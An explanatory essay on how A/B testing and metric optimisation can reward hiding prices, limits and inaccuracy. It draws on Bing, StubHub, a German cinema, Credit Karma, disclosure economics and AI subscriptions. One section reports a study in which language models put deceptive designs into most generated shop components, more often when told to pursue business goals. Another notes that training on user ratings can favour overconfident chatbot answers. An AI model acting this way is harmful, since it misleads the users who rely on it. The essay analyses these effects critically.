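# When A/B Tests Penalize Honest Expectation-Setting by AI Products

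## What do A/B tests measure, and what is honest expectation-setting?

In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Web companies use these tests to choose page layouts, search rankings and the wording of sign-up forms, and AI companies use them on chatbots and subscription plans. The winner is usually the version that brings in more sign-ups, revenue or return visits. Plain statements about what a product costs, what it gets wrong and what it cannot do can put people off, so a version that includes them may lose. If such versions lose often enough, repeated testing removes the statements, even if nobody at the company decided to mislead anyone. Buyers of AI products often have little information besides these statements, because a chatbot's wrong answers can read just like its right ones.

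### How an A/B test works

Large web companies run thousands or tens of thousands of these experiments a year, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. In an invented example, a company sells a tax assistant, a chatbot that helps people fill in their returns, for $20 a month. Its sign-up page includes a line saying that the subscription renews automatically and that the assistant cannot handle business income. A designer proposes a cleaner page without that line, and the company decides to test it.

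Software randomly assigns each visitor to one of two groups, called arms. The control arm gets the existing page, and the treatment arm gets the new one. The software often assigns visitors by running their identifiers through a hash function, which turns each identifier into an effectively random number, so that returning visitors see the same page. A rival's price cut or an approaching filing deadline affects both arms alike, so any difference beyond chance must come from the page, as *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a guide by Microsoft's experimentation team to the ways people misread test results, explains.

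Before the test starts, the company names a primary metric, the number that will decide the outcome. Here it is the share of visitors who subscribe. The test then runs for a set period, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise choosing a measure that gives an answer within a week or two. Say that 20,000 visitors land in each arm. Of those who see the old page, 880 subscribe (4.4%), and of those who see the new one, 1,000 do (5.0%). The gap of 0.6 percentage points might be luck, so an analyst compares it with the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

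$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

where *p* is the share who subscribe in an arm and *n* the number of visitors in it. The result is about 0.21 points. The gap is nearly three times that, and the usual 95% standard asks for roughly two. Two identical pages would still clear that bar about one time in twenty, and careful teams check their systems by running "A/A tests", in which both arms see the same thing. The new page has passed, so the company launches it to everyone, and it becomes the control for the next test.

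The company now knows quite precisely how visitors behaved on the page over two weeks, but not what subscribers thought they were buying. The test counts all 120 extra sign-ups the same way, though some may be people who found the old page cluttered and others may be small-business owners who will discover the omission when they do their taxes.

Companies still have good reason to defer to these results. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and in heavily optimized products such as Google's and Bing's search engines, the success rate on some measures is 10–20%. People also overlook good ideas. At Bing, a proposal for longer ad headlines sat in the backlog for more than six months before a developer tried it. The change raised revenue by 12%, then worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone,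 without making the measures of user experience significantly worse. A manager who wants to keep a disclosure that lost its test is therefore favoring intuition over a measurement, in an industry that has learned to distrust intuition.

### Combined scores and guardrails

Because a single number is a crude summary of a product, many companies define an overall evaluation criterion, a score that represents what the company wants from its experiments and often combines several measures. Bing's weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, which tracks how often people return to search. A good criterion must change measurably during the test and also predict how the business will do years later. Profit fails the second requirement because a company can increase it next week by raising prices and lose customers afterwards.

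Teams use guardrail metrics to decide whether a feature does too much damage to launch, not whether it has succeeded. Dmitriev and colleagues give page load time as the standard case. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, which is acceptable, but a large slowdown generally blocks the launch. A team can also fix a feature that damages a guardrail metric. Bing (2013) described a test of extra links inside advertisements, which raised revenue but worsened the user measures, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team cut the average number of ads per search, and the feature then earned tens of millions of dollars a year more with no net effect on users.

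These safeguards protect only what someone has thought to measure. Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics per experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Load time is easy to log automatically, but a company has to make a deliberate effort to find out whether subscribers understand the renewal terms.

### The Bing ranking bug

A worse product can win an A/B test outright. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft (2012), describes the best-known case, in which a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both figures fed directly into the long-term goals Bing's executives had set, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

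The explanation is simple once the numbers come apart. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become relatively more useful than the results. Kohavi and colleagues write the monthly number of distinct queries as a product:

$$\text{queries per month} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

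The experimenter fixes the first term by deciding how many users enter each arm of the A/B test. The second term should rise if people are satisfied. The third should generally fall, provided that users finish what they came to do, but the bug raised it. The paper therefore recommends sessions per user as the key measure and warns against using query counts or revenue alone.

Bing's bug was an accident, and anyone who looked at the results page could see it. The problem at Amazon was less obvious. Linden (2012), who had worked there, recalled in a blog post that pop-up ads won the company's A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were reducing both customer happiness and revenue in the longer term. He gives no figures, but his account differs from the Bing case in that Amazon acted on the misleading result.

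### Three places where an AI product sets expectations

Honest expectation-setting means telling users, before they rely on or pay for a product, what it costs, what it can get wrong and what it cannot do. An AI product can do this in its offer, its introduction and its answers.

The offer covers price, renewal and usage limits. A lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude subscriptions concerns a few words about usage. The company sold its Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan, which costs $17 to $20. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but subscribers also had weekly limits that did not rise in the same proportion. The plaintiffs calculate that, for one model, the two plans gave 3.5 and 6 times Pro's weekly usage. In November 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let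 part of the case go forward because people who pay by the month could plausibly think the promise applied to monthly usage. At this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it has not found that Anthropic deceived anyone.

Anthropic replies that customers should understand the multiple as applying per session, as a help page explained. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, the judge noted that this explanation was two links away from the main sales pages, and he dismissed several other claims. At least one Anthropic sales page, *Where builders push boundaries*, did print "per session" beside each price. More recent wording, in Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, promises five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week", which leaves a buyer much less to work out.

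The Max dispute is about wording and isn't evidence about A/B testing, but Anthropic has also experimented with what it offers. In April 2026 it tested leaving Claude Code, its programming agent, out of the $20 plan for what its head of growth said were about 2% of new sign-ups. Willison (2026) recounts in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that the company also changed its public pricing page, so people outside the experiment saw the new terms. The head of growth called that a mistake, and the company changed the page back. Willison, a software developer and blogger who was already paying for the $200 plan, wrote that the episode had shaken his trust in Anthropic's openness about pricing. The test did not include existing subscribers, so comparing its groups could not have measured his reaction.

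The introduction tells a new user what the system is and how far to rely on it. The invented tax assistant might open with a screen explaining that it is a language model that sometimes misstates tax rules, and that users should check any figure before filing. Or it might open with "Meet your personal tax expert". The two screens prepare people to treat the same software's output quite differently.

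The last place is the answer itself. Suppose a user asks the assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, and the rule depends on facts she has not given. An honest assistant says so and asks for them, or admits that it does not know. If she has already claimed the deduction and the rule forbids it, honesty means disagreeing with her and warning her about a penalty. How sure the answer sounds also matters. Calibration is the match between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right, and a badly calibrated assistant misleads people even when most of its answers are correct.

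A company can set expectations well in one of these places and badly in another, so a clear price page doesn't mean that the chatbot admits what it doesn't know. The company is also likely to judge each place by different measures: the offer by sign-ups, the introduction by how many people continue past it, and the answer by ratings and return visits.

### Dark patterns

Leaving out a product's limits is one of many ways designers can shape a choice. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend or would not make if informed. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) made the first large count of dark patterns in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Their automated browser visited about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping sites, added goods to the cart and went on towards the checkout, recording the text on the pages. Software grouped similar text, and the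 researchers read through the groups.

The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those they examined. The most common were messages that stock was running low (632), countdown timers on discounts (393) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313). The researchers had the browser return every four hours for five days to find out which of the changing messages were false, and they identified 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites.

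Mathur and colleagues found far fewer patterns that hide the terms of a purchase: 14 hidden subscriptions, 5 cases of hidden costs, and 31 services that were easy to join but hard to cancel. These counts may be too low, because such charges often appear only at the end of a purchase, and in a trial on 100 product pages the browser reached the checkout on just 66. The researchers describe their totals as a lower bound, since they looked only at text on a sample of each site's pages.

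Later work on other parts of the web has found higher rates. In 2024, consumer protection officials from 26 countries examined the websites and apps of 642 traders selling subscriptions. ICPEN (2024), the international network that organized the review, reported at least one dark pattern at 75.7% of the traders and two or more at 66.8%. The difference between 11% and 76% is not evidence that dark patterns became more common, because the review covered a different kind of seller and used a different method.

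Neither count shows how the patterns got there. Mathur and colleagues found them more often on popular sites. That could be because heavy testing produces them, but it could equally be because popular sites have bigger marketing departments. The concept of dark patterns also covers only part of honest expectation-setting. A button that shames people for declining a discount is a dark pattern even if every fact on the page is right. An overconfident paragraph from a chatbot is hardly an interface design, and a search of checkout pages would never find it.

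### Testing and training

User approval can also shape an AI product through training, which people easily confuse with A/B testing. In an A/B test, the company has already written both pages or built both models, and users' behavior determines which one it keeps. Training changes the model itself by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. When a developer uses ratings as a reward, it collects people's judgments of individual answers, which can come from a thumbs-up button. It often fits a second model to predict those judgments, then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

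An A/B test compares a few candidates that somebody designed, and a manager can put the two tax pages side by side and see which line is missing. Training, by contrast, searches an enormous range of possible behavior through many small adjustments, and may produce a way of answering that nobody proposed. No one can see this behavior by reading the parameters, so developers have to discover it by questioning the model. If they dislike it, they must retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

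Both procedures still select for approval. If people rate a confident answer about the home office above an accurate one that asks for more facts, training on their ratings will make confident answers more common. The company may then A/B test the new model against the old one, with return visits as the primary metric. Users who liked the confident answers may well come back more often, and the new model would then win a test that might have caught the shift toward confident answers.

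## Why can the less honest version win a test?

When a disclosure works, some people decide not to buy. A shop owner who wants help with her taxes reads that an AI assistant cannot handle business income, and she leaves the page. Without that line, she would have subscribed and become a misled buyer, someone who signs up but would not have if they had known the main terms or limits. The disclosure saves her from a useless purchase, but it also means the honest page gets one fewer subscription in the A/B test.

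### What the comparison leaves out

Whether the company does better without her depends on three amounts. Let *v* be what a misled buyer pays before she cancels, *c* what the company spends on her refunds and support requests, and *k* the profit it later loses because she warns her friends or leaves a bad review. Assume for now that the honest page turns away misled buyers and nobody else. Each misled buyer then adds

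$$v - c - k$$

to the vague page's profit, and honesty pays overall when *c* + *k* is greater than *v*.

If the primary metric is sign-ups or revenue over the first few weeks, the company counts every misled buyer it turns away as a loss of *v* and seldom subtracts anything. Refunds and support calls come later and often fall on another team's budget. The company could still work out *c*, because it knows which page each subscriber saw and an analyst can add up the refunds for each arm.

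Damage to reputation is much harder to trace. If the shop owner warns a friend who visits the site next month anyway, the software will assign him to one of the two pages at random, so her warning is as likely to lose a sale for the honest page as for the vague one. Bad word of mouth therefore lowers sign-ups in both arms and cancels out when the analyst compares them. Running the test for longer does not help, because the warnings keep reaching both groups.

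### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells an AI assistant for $20 a month and sends 100,000 visitors to each of two sign-up pages. The vague page gets 5,000 subscribers, of whom 1,500 are misled about the product. The honest page gets only the 3,500 who know what they are buying, which is 30% fewer. Informed subscribers stay for ten months on average and pay $200 over the year. Misled subscribers cancel after two months and pay $40. Each misled subscriber also costs the company $25 in refunds and support and $40 in lost future sales.

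| What the company counts | Vague page | Honest page |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Payments in the first month | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Payments over a year | $760,000 | $700,000 |
| The same, less refunds and support | $722,500 | $700,000 |
| The same, less lost future custom | $662,500 | $700,000 |

The vague page's sign-up rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than the honest page's. This difference is nearly 17 times the standard error, so it isn't due to luck, but the extra sign-ups all come from people who will regret subscribing.

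The vague page's lead shrinks as the company counts more of what happens after signup. Misled buyers make up 30% of the page's subscribers but contribute only about 8% of its payments over the year, so waiting would remove most of the apparent advantage. Subtracting refunds and support leaves a lead of $22,500, or $15 for each misled buyer. The honest page is therefore better if each misled buyer costs the company more than $15 in future business. At $40, the honest page is ahead by $37,500, an amount the test could not show however many visitors took part.

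How the choice looks to a manager also depends on which page the company already uses. If it uses the vague page, adding the disclosure seems to lose 1,500 subscriptions the company had been counting on. Amazon faced the problem in this form when it tested clearer sign-up pages for Prime. Removing the disclosure looks like growth if the company started with the honest page.

Honesty can be less profitable even when all the costs are counted. If misled buyers forget about the subscription and keep paying for ten months, each is worth $200, far more than the $65 in costs. Those costs also depend on customers finding out that they were misled. An unexpected renewal charge appears on a card statement, so the buyer can complain about it. A customer may never discover that an answer about a tax deduction was wrong, or the tax authority may question the deduction two years later, when the customer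 no longer connects it with the assistant. A company may therefore have less financial reason to be honest about accuracy than about price.

### Warnings that put off the wrong people

In the model so far, an honest page loses only misled buyers. But a badly written warning also drives away people who would have benefited. "This assistant makes mistakes and you should not rely on it" may be true, but an employee with one job and a simple tax return can't tell from it that the tool would suit her. If the warning is instead "This assistant cannot handle business income," she can see that the limit doesn't affect her, and the shop owner knows to look elsewhere.

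Losing people the product suits is expensive because they are the best customers. In the worked example, the honest page's final advantage of $37,500 equals the yearly payments of about 188 informed subscribers. If the warning scares away more than that, roughly 5% of the 3,500, the company would do better with the vague page. The people scared away also miss out on a tool that would have helped with their taxes.

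The company cannot tell from the sign-up count whether it has made this mistake. If only 1,000 of the vague page's 5,000 subscribers are misled, and the honest page turns away those 1,000 along with 500 people who would have been satisfied, the test gives the same result as before, 5,000 against 3,500. But the vague page now earns $775,000 after all costs, and the honest page $700,000. A manager who restores every disclosure that lost its test will sometimes restore a bad one. To avoid this, the company has to find out who left and why. It may then be able to rewrite the warning so that people who would be satisfied stay.

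### Selection without intent

A company can mislead customers without anyone there intending to. Suppose a team tests 40 small changes to its sign-up page in a year. Four make the offer more attractive, and four make the terms easier to miss. Each of these eight changes raises sign-ups by 2%, and the other 32 have no effect. If the tests are large enough to detect such effects, a team that launches every winner will launch all eight and report growth of about 17%, half of it from the changes that obscured the terms.

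The designers may have thought of the four confusing changes as tidying up, such as shortening a sentence or moving a paragraph further down the page. Each change becomes part of the next control, so later tests start from a page that is already less clear. Large companies can test very many variants this way. Douglas Bowman, who had led visual design at Google, complained in 2009 that a team there could not decide between two blues, so it was testing 41 shades between them.

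Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, gives an extreme example in which a designer swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons on a form for joining a marketing list, and more people join because they are confused. The change looks like a success if the number of people joining is the only measure. Dickinson, a law professor, thinks that unclear wording often starts innocently, when designers try to make a text shorter or catchier, and that this wording then does better in tests that measure clicks. In the United States, a design can break consumer protection law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even if the designer meant well.

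Something similar can happen with advertising labels. Shrinking the word "Sponsored" beside a search result will probably bring the advertisement more clicks, some from people who mistake it for an ordinary result. In 2020 Google changed its labels, making advertisements hard to tell from other results, and withdrew the design after users objected publicly. Most changes to a sign-up page are too small to provoke such protest.

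Companies also use A/B tests to refine tricks they intend. A company that puts a fake countdown timer on a shopping page, for example, can test how long the timer should run to make customers hurry without giving up. The finished page doesn't show whether the company intended the trick. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, write that such designs are "presumably proliferating" because companies' secret tests have shown them to be profitable. This is a reasonable guess, but outsiders rarely see the tests that could confirm it.

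With automation, no employee needs to read the version that wins. Willis's *Deception by Design* describes companies whose software produces large numbers of advertisements and web pages, each tailored to a narrow group of customers at a particular moment. She argues that where deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms optimized only for profit "will inevitably engage in deception", even if no human intended it.

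"Inevitably" is too strong if the software can choose only among harmless options, such as button colors, because it can't select a deceptive version it has no way to reach. Her claim is also too mild in one respect, because deception can spread even where it lowers profit. Software maximizes the profit that the company measures, and in the worked example that figure leaves out lost future business. An algorithm given the first month's payments as its target would choose the vague page, although the company would earn $37,500 more with the honest one.

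### AI that drafts the variants

Companies increasingly have AI write the pages they test. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined what AI produces before any users have seen it. They asked four language models to code 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a membership form. A third of the requests mentioned nobody's interests, a third told the model to serve the business, with goals such as maximizing sales and the share of visitors who buy, and a third listed usability principles, such as giving clear feedback. Designers then checked all 1,080 results by hand against a published classification of deceptive designs.

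They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components. The share was 52.5% when the request mentioned no interests and 68.3% when it listed business goals. These were ordinary goals that a manager might write, and none called for deception. With the usability principles, the share was 46.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Deceptive designs appeared in 5.6% of the search panels, but in 95.8% of the membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of the cancellation pages. Some cancellation pages let members pause a membership but not end it. About two-thirds of the sign-up forms collected personal details without a privacy policy explaining how the shop would use them.

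These percentages depend on a broad definition. Chen and colleagues counted a brightly colored button as deceptive if the model explained that the color was meant to create urgency or a positive feeling. Many people would not call that deception, and color accounts for about a fifth of the instances recorded. The models also date from early 2025 and have since been replaced by far more capable ones. The study involved no A/B tests or customers, so it cannot show which designs would have survived testing. It does suggest that a company that lets AI draft its sign-up pages may have plenty of misleading variants to choose from, and that naming the metric in the request makes them more common before the test begins.

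Asking the models for more ethical designs had a limited effect. In a second experiment with two of the models and six kinds of component, 54.2% of the components had deceptive designs when the request mentioned no interests. The share was 48.6% when Chen and colleagues told the models to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, and 38.9% when they supplied a list of human values, including informed consent and privacy. These differences were not statistically significant.

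### Why sellers should disclose everything

If vague pages leave customers disappointed, a competitor should be able to win them by being frank. Economists have an even stronger argument for expecting honesty, one that requires no competitor. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie.

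If the label promises "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, they should assume a box without a label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst the label allows, the seller gains nothing from vagueness and may as well print the true number.

The argument applies to any quality that a buyer can check afterward. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the price buyers would pay for a product they knew to be of quality *i*, and let *p*(*D*) be the price they would pay after hearing only a vague statement *D*. A seller can always reveal the exact quality and collect *p<sub>i</sub>*, so it will choose the vague statement only if

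$$p(D) \geq p_i.$$

But buyers who can't tell which of several qualities they are getting will pay less than they would for the best. The seller with the best product therefore earns more by revealing its quality. Once that seller has done so, the next best has the same incentive, and so on down to the worst. Grossman shows that even a monopolist who will never meet the customer again should disclose everything.

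Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of information but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds something only when it is very unfavorable. So the salesman's best reply is to tell the buyer everything.

If every visitor to a sign-up page reasoned like this, the shop owner would take the page's silence about business income as a sign that the assistant cannot handle it. The vague page would not mislead anyone into buying, and the honest page would do no worse than the vague one.

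The theory assumes a lot about both buyers and sellers. Milgrom's buyer must be able to tell that the salesman is withholding something, but a visitor who has never wondered about business income does not know that anything is missing. Grossman also assumes that the seller can state the facts, and the buyer can verify them, with little effort or expense. He points out that this fails for a doctor who wants to describe his research on ulcers, since the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to say but nearly impossible to verify. An AI system's accuracy is similarly hard to convey. A single error rate is of little use to someone whose questions are unusually hard or easy, and a full account may be too long to read. Shortening it to a general warning may put off the wrong people.

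Laboratory evidence suggests that buyers are less suspicious than the theory requires. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held private information and decided whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when the other player revealed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this quite accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do. A simple game is very different from a subscription page, but someone who uses a tax assistant once a year also gets little feedback.

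### Why competition may not end concealment

Grossman and Milgrom assume that buyers notice what a seller has left out and expect the worst. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson assume that some buyers never think about the missing item, which reverses the conclusion. They call a cost or drawback "shrouded" when a company hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

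Their main example is a hotel. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide, and a typical guest spends another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives Hilton to advertise the room at $80 and recover the other $20 from the extras. A rival called Transparent charges $100, makes its extras free and warns everyone about Hilton's prices.

The campaign fails even if every traveler reads and understands it. A guest who knows about the extras can book Hilton's $80 room, bring a cell phone and take a taxi. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, her stay is equivalent to spending $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100. The campaign therefore teaches Hilton's customers to get a better deal at Hilton instead of switching to Transparent. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing." Correcting a customer's mistake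 makes her less profitable, so neither hotel has a reason to do it.

Concealment survives in this model only if enough guests are inattentive, because they pay for the cheap rooms. Let *α* be their share of all guests. Hilton then earns an average of $20*α* per guest from extras, and competition brings the room price down to $100 − $20*α*. An attentive guest pays that price plus $10 of inconvenience, and she prefers Hilton to Transparent if

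$$100 - 20\alpha + 10 < 100, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \alpha > \frac{10}{20}.$$

With these numbers, concealment can last if more than half the guests are inattentive. In general, their share must exceed the cost of avoiding the extra charge divided by the highest charge the company can impose. If the share is lower, the model has an equilibrium in which companies show their prices.

The result is bleaker when nobody can avoid the fee, as with the mandatory ticket fees that StubHub held back until checkout in an experiment. An attentive guest would then pay Hilton $80 plus $20, the same total that Transparent charges, so she has no reason to switch. Inattentive guests still choose Hilton for its lower advertised price. Gabaix and Laibson find that concealment is the only equilibrium in this case, as long as some buyers remain inattentive.

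Customers do learn. Gabaix and Laibson mention evidence that people pay fewer extra bank fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and companies invent new charges. An AI company can change its usage limits or introduce a new kind of credit more easily than a hotel can come up with a new fee.

The hotel model suits prices better than it suits accuracy, because a customer who learns that a chatbot misstates tax rules does not get a bargain by working around the errors. Gabaix and Laibson's mutual fund example is closer. If a fund company explains that picking stocks does not work and that fees matter most, its customer will move to an index fund, which earns the industry very little. Similarly, an AI company that explains how assistants get taxes wrong may send its readers to an accountant instead of to its own, more careful product.

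In all these cases, companies conceal things because it is profitable. Gabaix and Laibson also cite a different explanation from Ayres and Nalebuff, who suggest that companies are partly to blame for being shortsighted and would earn more in the long run with cheaper extras and a better reputation. The invented AI company is in that position. It would gain $37,500 by keeping its honest page, but it launches the vague one because its test left out the cost of a bad reputation.

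## What have experiments on prices and claims found?

In the invented example, the company lost 30% of its sign-ups by being honest. StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events, measured a real penalty in August 2015. At the time, the site showed buyers the full price from the first page. For about ten days, it kept that version for half of its US visitors and tested drip pricing on the other half, showing them a lower price first and adding the mandatory fees only at checkout. The fees were roughly 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping.

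*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the behavior of several million StubHub users. Those who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more over ten days than those who saw them at the start, and were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once. Showing the fees at the start therefore cost StubHub about 17% of the revenue it would have earned by showing them late.

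The late fees also changed which tickets people bought. Buyers in that arm paid 5.4% more on average and more often chose seats in the first few rows. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so leaving it out makes the better seats look closer in price than they are. Blake and colleagues estimate how much of the extra revenue came from this upgrading by adding the two effects:

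$$14.1\% + 5.4\% \approx 19.5\%, \qquad \frac{5.4}{19.5} \approx 28\%$$

When StubHub shows its fees up front, at least 28% of the revenue it loses comes from customers choosing cheaper tickets, and the rest comes from customers who don't buy. The 28% is a minimum because showing fees late in the purchase also attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing. If these people mostly choose cheap tickets, they lower the average price and hide some of the other customers' upgrading to more expensive tickets.

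In StubHub's click records, visitors who first saw prices without fees were 19% more likely to select a ticket than visitors who saw the total from the start. Once the fees appeared at the final step, the first group was almost 45% less likely to complete the purchase, but so many more of them had reached that step that StubHub still made more sales. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for a cheaper seat.

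For the first half hour of the test, the software mistakenly put everyone who logged in into the late-fee arm. It also sent too many users of one browser and operating system there. Blake and colleagues excluded both groups, about a third of the traffic, and report that the main results hold when they are included.

StubHub also assigned browsers rather than people, which is harder to correct for. Someone put off by the full price on her phone could return on her laptop, land in the other arm and count as a sale for the version that showed fees late. A 2012 StubHub experiment avoids this problem because it assigned whole events. StubHub showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and some fans may have switched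 to a match that looked cheaper. Still, it is close to the 2015 result.

In a 2025 lawsuit against Live Nation and Ticketmaster, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Ticketmaster's internal research showed people were less likely to buy tickets when they knew the true cost from the start. The FTC also alleged that the company kept hiding its fees after learning this. The agency's summary of the case gives no figures for the research.

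### Whether customers learn

Hidden fees should bring in less money as customers come to expect them. To look for this effect, Blake and colleagues grouped visitors by how many earlier visits to StubHub came from the same browser.

| Earlier visits | Share of users | Extra revenue with late fees | Extra chance of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 67% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 27% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
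| 10 or more | 6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |

The most frequent visitors reacted less than new visitors, but they still spent 15% more when the fees appeared late. Because there were few frequent visitors, the difference in revenue between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The difference in their chance of buying is barely statistically significant.

These visitors are also a poor test of learning. StubHub had included fees in its prices since January 2014, so regular users had good reason to believe that the price on the first page included them.

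A better test came in September 2015, when StubHub began showing fees only at checkout across the whole site. Buyers from the late-fee arm had already bought tickets this way, while buyers from the other arm were seeing fees at checkout for the first time. If one purchase were enough to teach people what to expect, the first group should have chosen cheaper tickets than the second. But over the next three months, the two groups spent about the same amount when they bought.

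This weakens the argument that the problem of hidden charges corrects itself as customers learn. One purchase teaches a customer that StubHub charges a fee, but she still has to calculate it for each seat she considers or go to the checkout to see the total. Visitors who were shown the fee late were twice as likely as the others to open three or more listings, and some of them were probably checking totals this way. Most people also buy concert tickets too rarely to get much practice, while someone who buys the same groceries every week has a much better chance of learning what they really cost.

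Being on guard does not fully protect people either. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a mock streaming service and made six choices about their privacy. The researchers told half of them to pick the most protective setting every time. Participants, including many who had been given this instruction, gave up more privacy when the design nagged them to reconsider, made important information less prominent or required extra clicks to refuse.

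StubHub saw little sign that late fees were driving customers away. Over the following year, buyers in the late-fee arm were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site than buyers in the other arm. Among people who had logged in before the experiment began, the difference was close to zero. The comparison cannot show whether StubHub would have kept more customers by continuing to display full prices, because both groups were facing late fees by then.

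### A surcharge that buyers walked away from

Obscuring a surcharge produced no extra sales at a large German cinema. In *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter (2020) followed 34,902 customers of the cinema's online store for almost nine months, from April 2017 to January 2018. Tickets for 3D films carried a surcharge of €3, around 40% of the base price. One group of customers saw the full price on the page where they chose their tickets. A second saw the base price and the surcharge on separate lines, and a third saw only the base price, with a footnote that mentioned a surcharge but not its amount. Everyone saw the total on the next page.

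On their first attempt, 51.0% of the footnote group selected tickets, compared with 45.7% of those who saw the full price. The extra customers left once they saw the total. In both groups, about 52% eventually bought tickets for the showing they had first clicked on, many of them on a later visit. Putting the surcharge on its own line made no significant difference at either stage. Repeat purchases and revenue did not change significantly either.

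The study had a null result, but it was large enough to detect an effect on purchases as large as StubHub's. Such an effect would have been about seven percentage points, and the margin of error was about 1.4 points either way. The researchers also assigned customer accounts to groups instead of browsers, so customers stayed in the same group when they switched from a phone to a laptop.

The outcome of the cinema's test would have depended on its primary metric. The footnote beat the clear price by more than five points on tickets selected, but the two tied on purchases. If the cinema had judged by tickets selected, it would have adopted a less honest page that earned it nothing extra, when it could have kept the clear price at no cost. At StubHub, showing fees late won on both measures.

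Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues suggest several reasons why StubHub's customers went through with the purchase when the cinema's did not. People may care more about a concert than a film, so by the time they see the fees they are already attached to the idea of going. They may also fear that the event will sell out if they hesitate, whereas a film usually has another showing. And the cinema's 40% surcharge may have been too large to overlook. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the surcharge's size and the ease of backing out.

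Blake and colleagues object that backing out is easy at StubHub too, since a buyer only has to click to the previous page. Clicking back is easy, but a cinema customer who backs out returns to a single ticket price and now knows what the surcharge adds, while a StubHub customer returns to a long list of seats whose prices all leave out the fee. This helps explain why the StubHub customer ends up with a more expensive ticket, but it explains less about why StubHub gained 14% more buyers.

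Familiarity probably mattered as well. German cinemas charge nearly the same 3D surcharge everywhere, so a typical customer already knew about it, and the footnote reminded anyone who had forgotten. So the cinema's least honest page hid little. At StubHub, by contrast, two-thirds of the users had no recorded earlier visits, and users in the late-fee arm saw only base prices until checkout.

### "Pre-approved" against "excellent odds"

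Both groups of ticket buyers saw the full price before they paid. But a customer may have to act on a claim about the future before she can find out whether it is true. Credit Karma, a US company that offers free credit scores, also advertises credit cards issued by other firms. According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), the company told members between 2018 and 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for cards when no card issuer had approved them. The FTC also alleged that for many of these offers, issuers turned down almost a third of applicants.

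The FTC alleges that in Credit Karma's A/B tests, more people clicked on "pre-approved" than on a statement that they had "Excellent" odds of approval. The public version of the complaint blacks out the size of the gain, so readers can't tell how much better the stronger wording did. The FTC also quotes internal documents that attribute the higher click rate to the "certainty" that "pre-approved" gave people.

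That explanation makes sense, because applying for a card can hurt the applicant. The issuer checks her credit record, and the check can lower her score even if she is turned down. Even someone with excellent odds therefore has to consider whether she might be rejected, and the word "pre-approved" removes that doubt. The more accurate wording lost because it preserved the doubt, which people needed to decide well.

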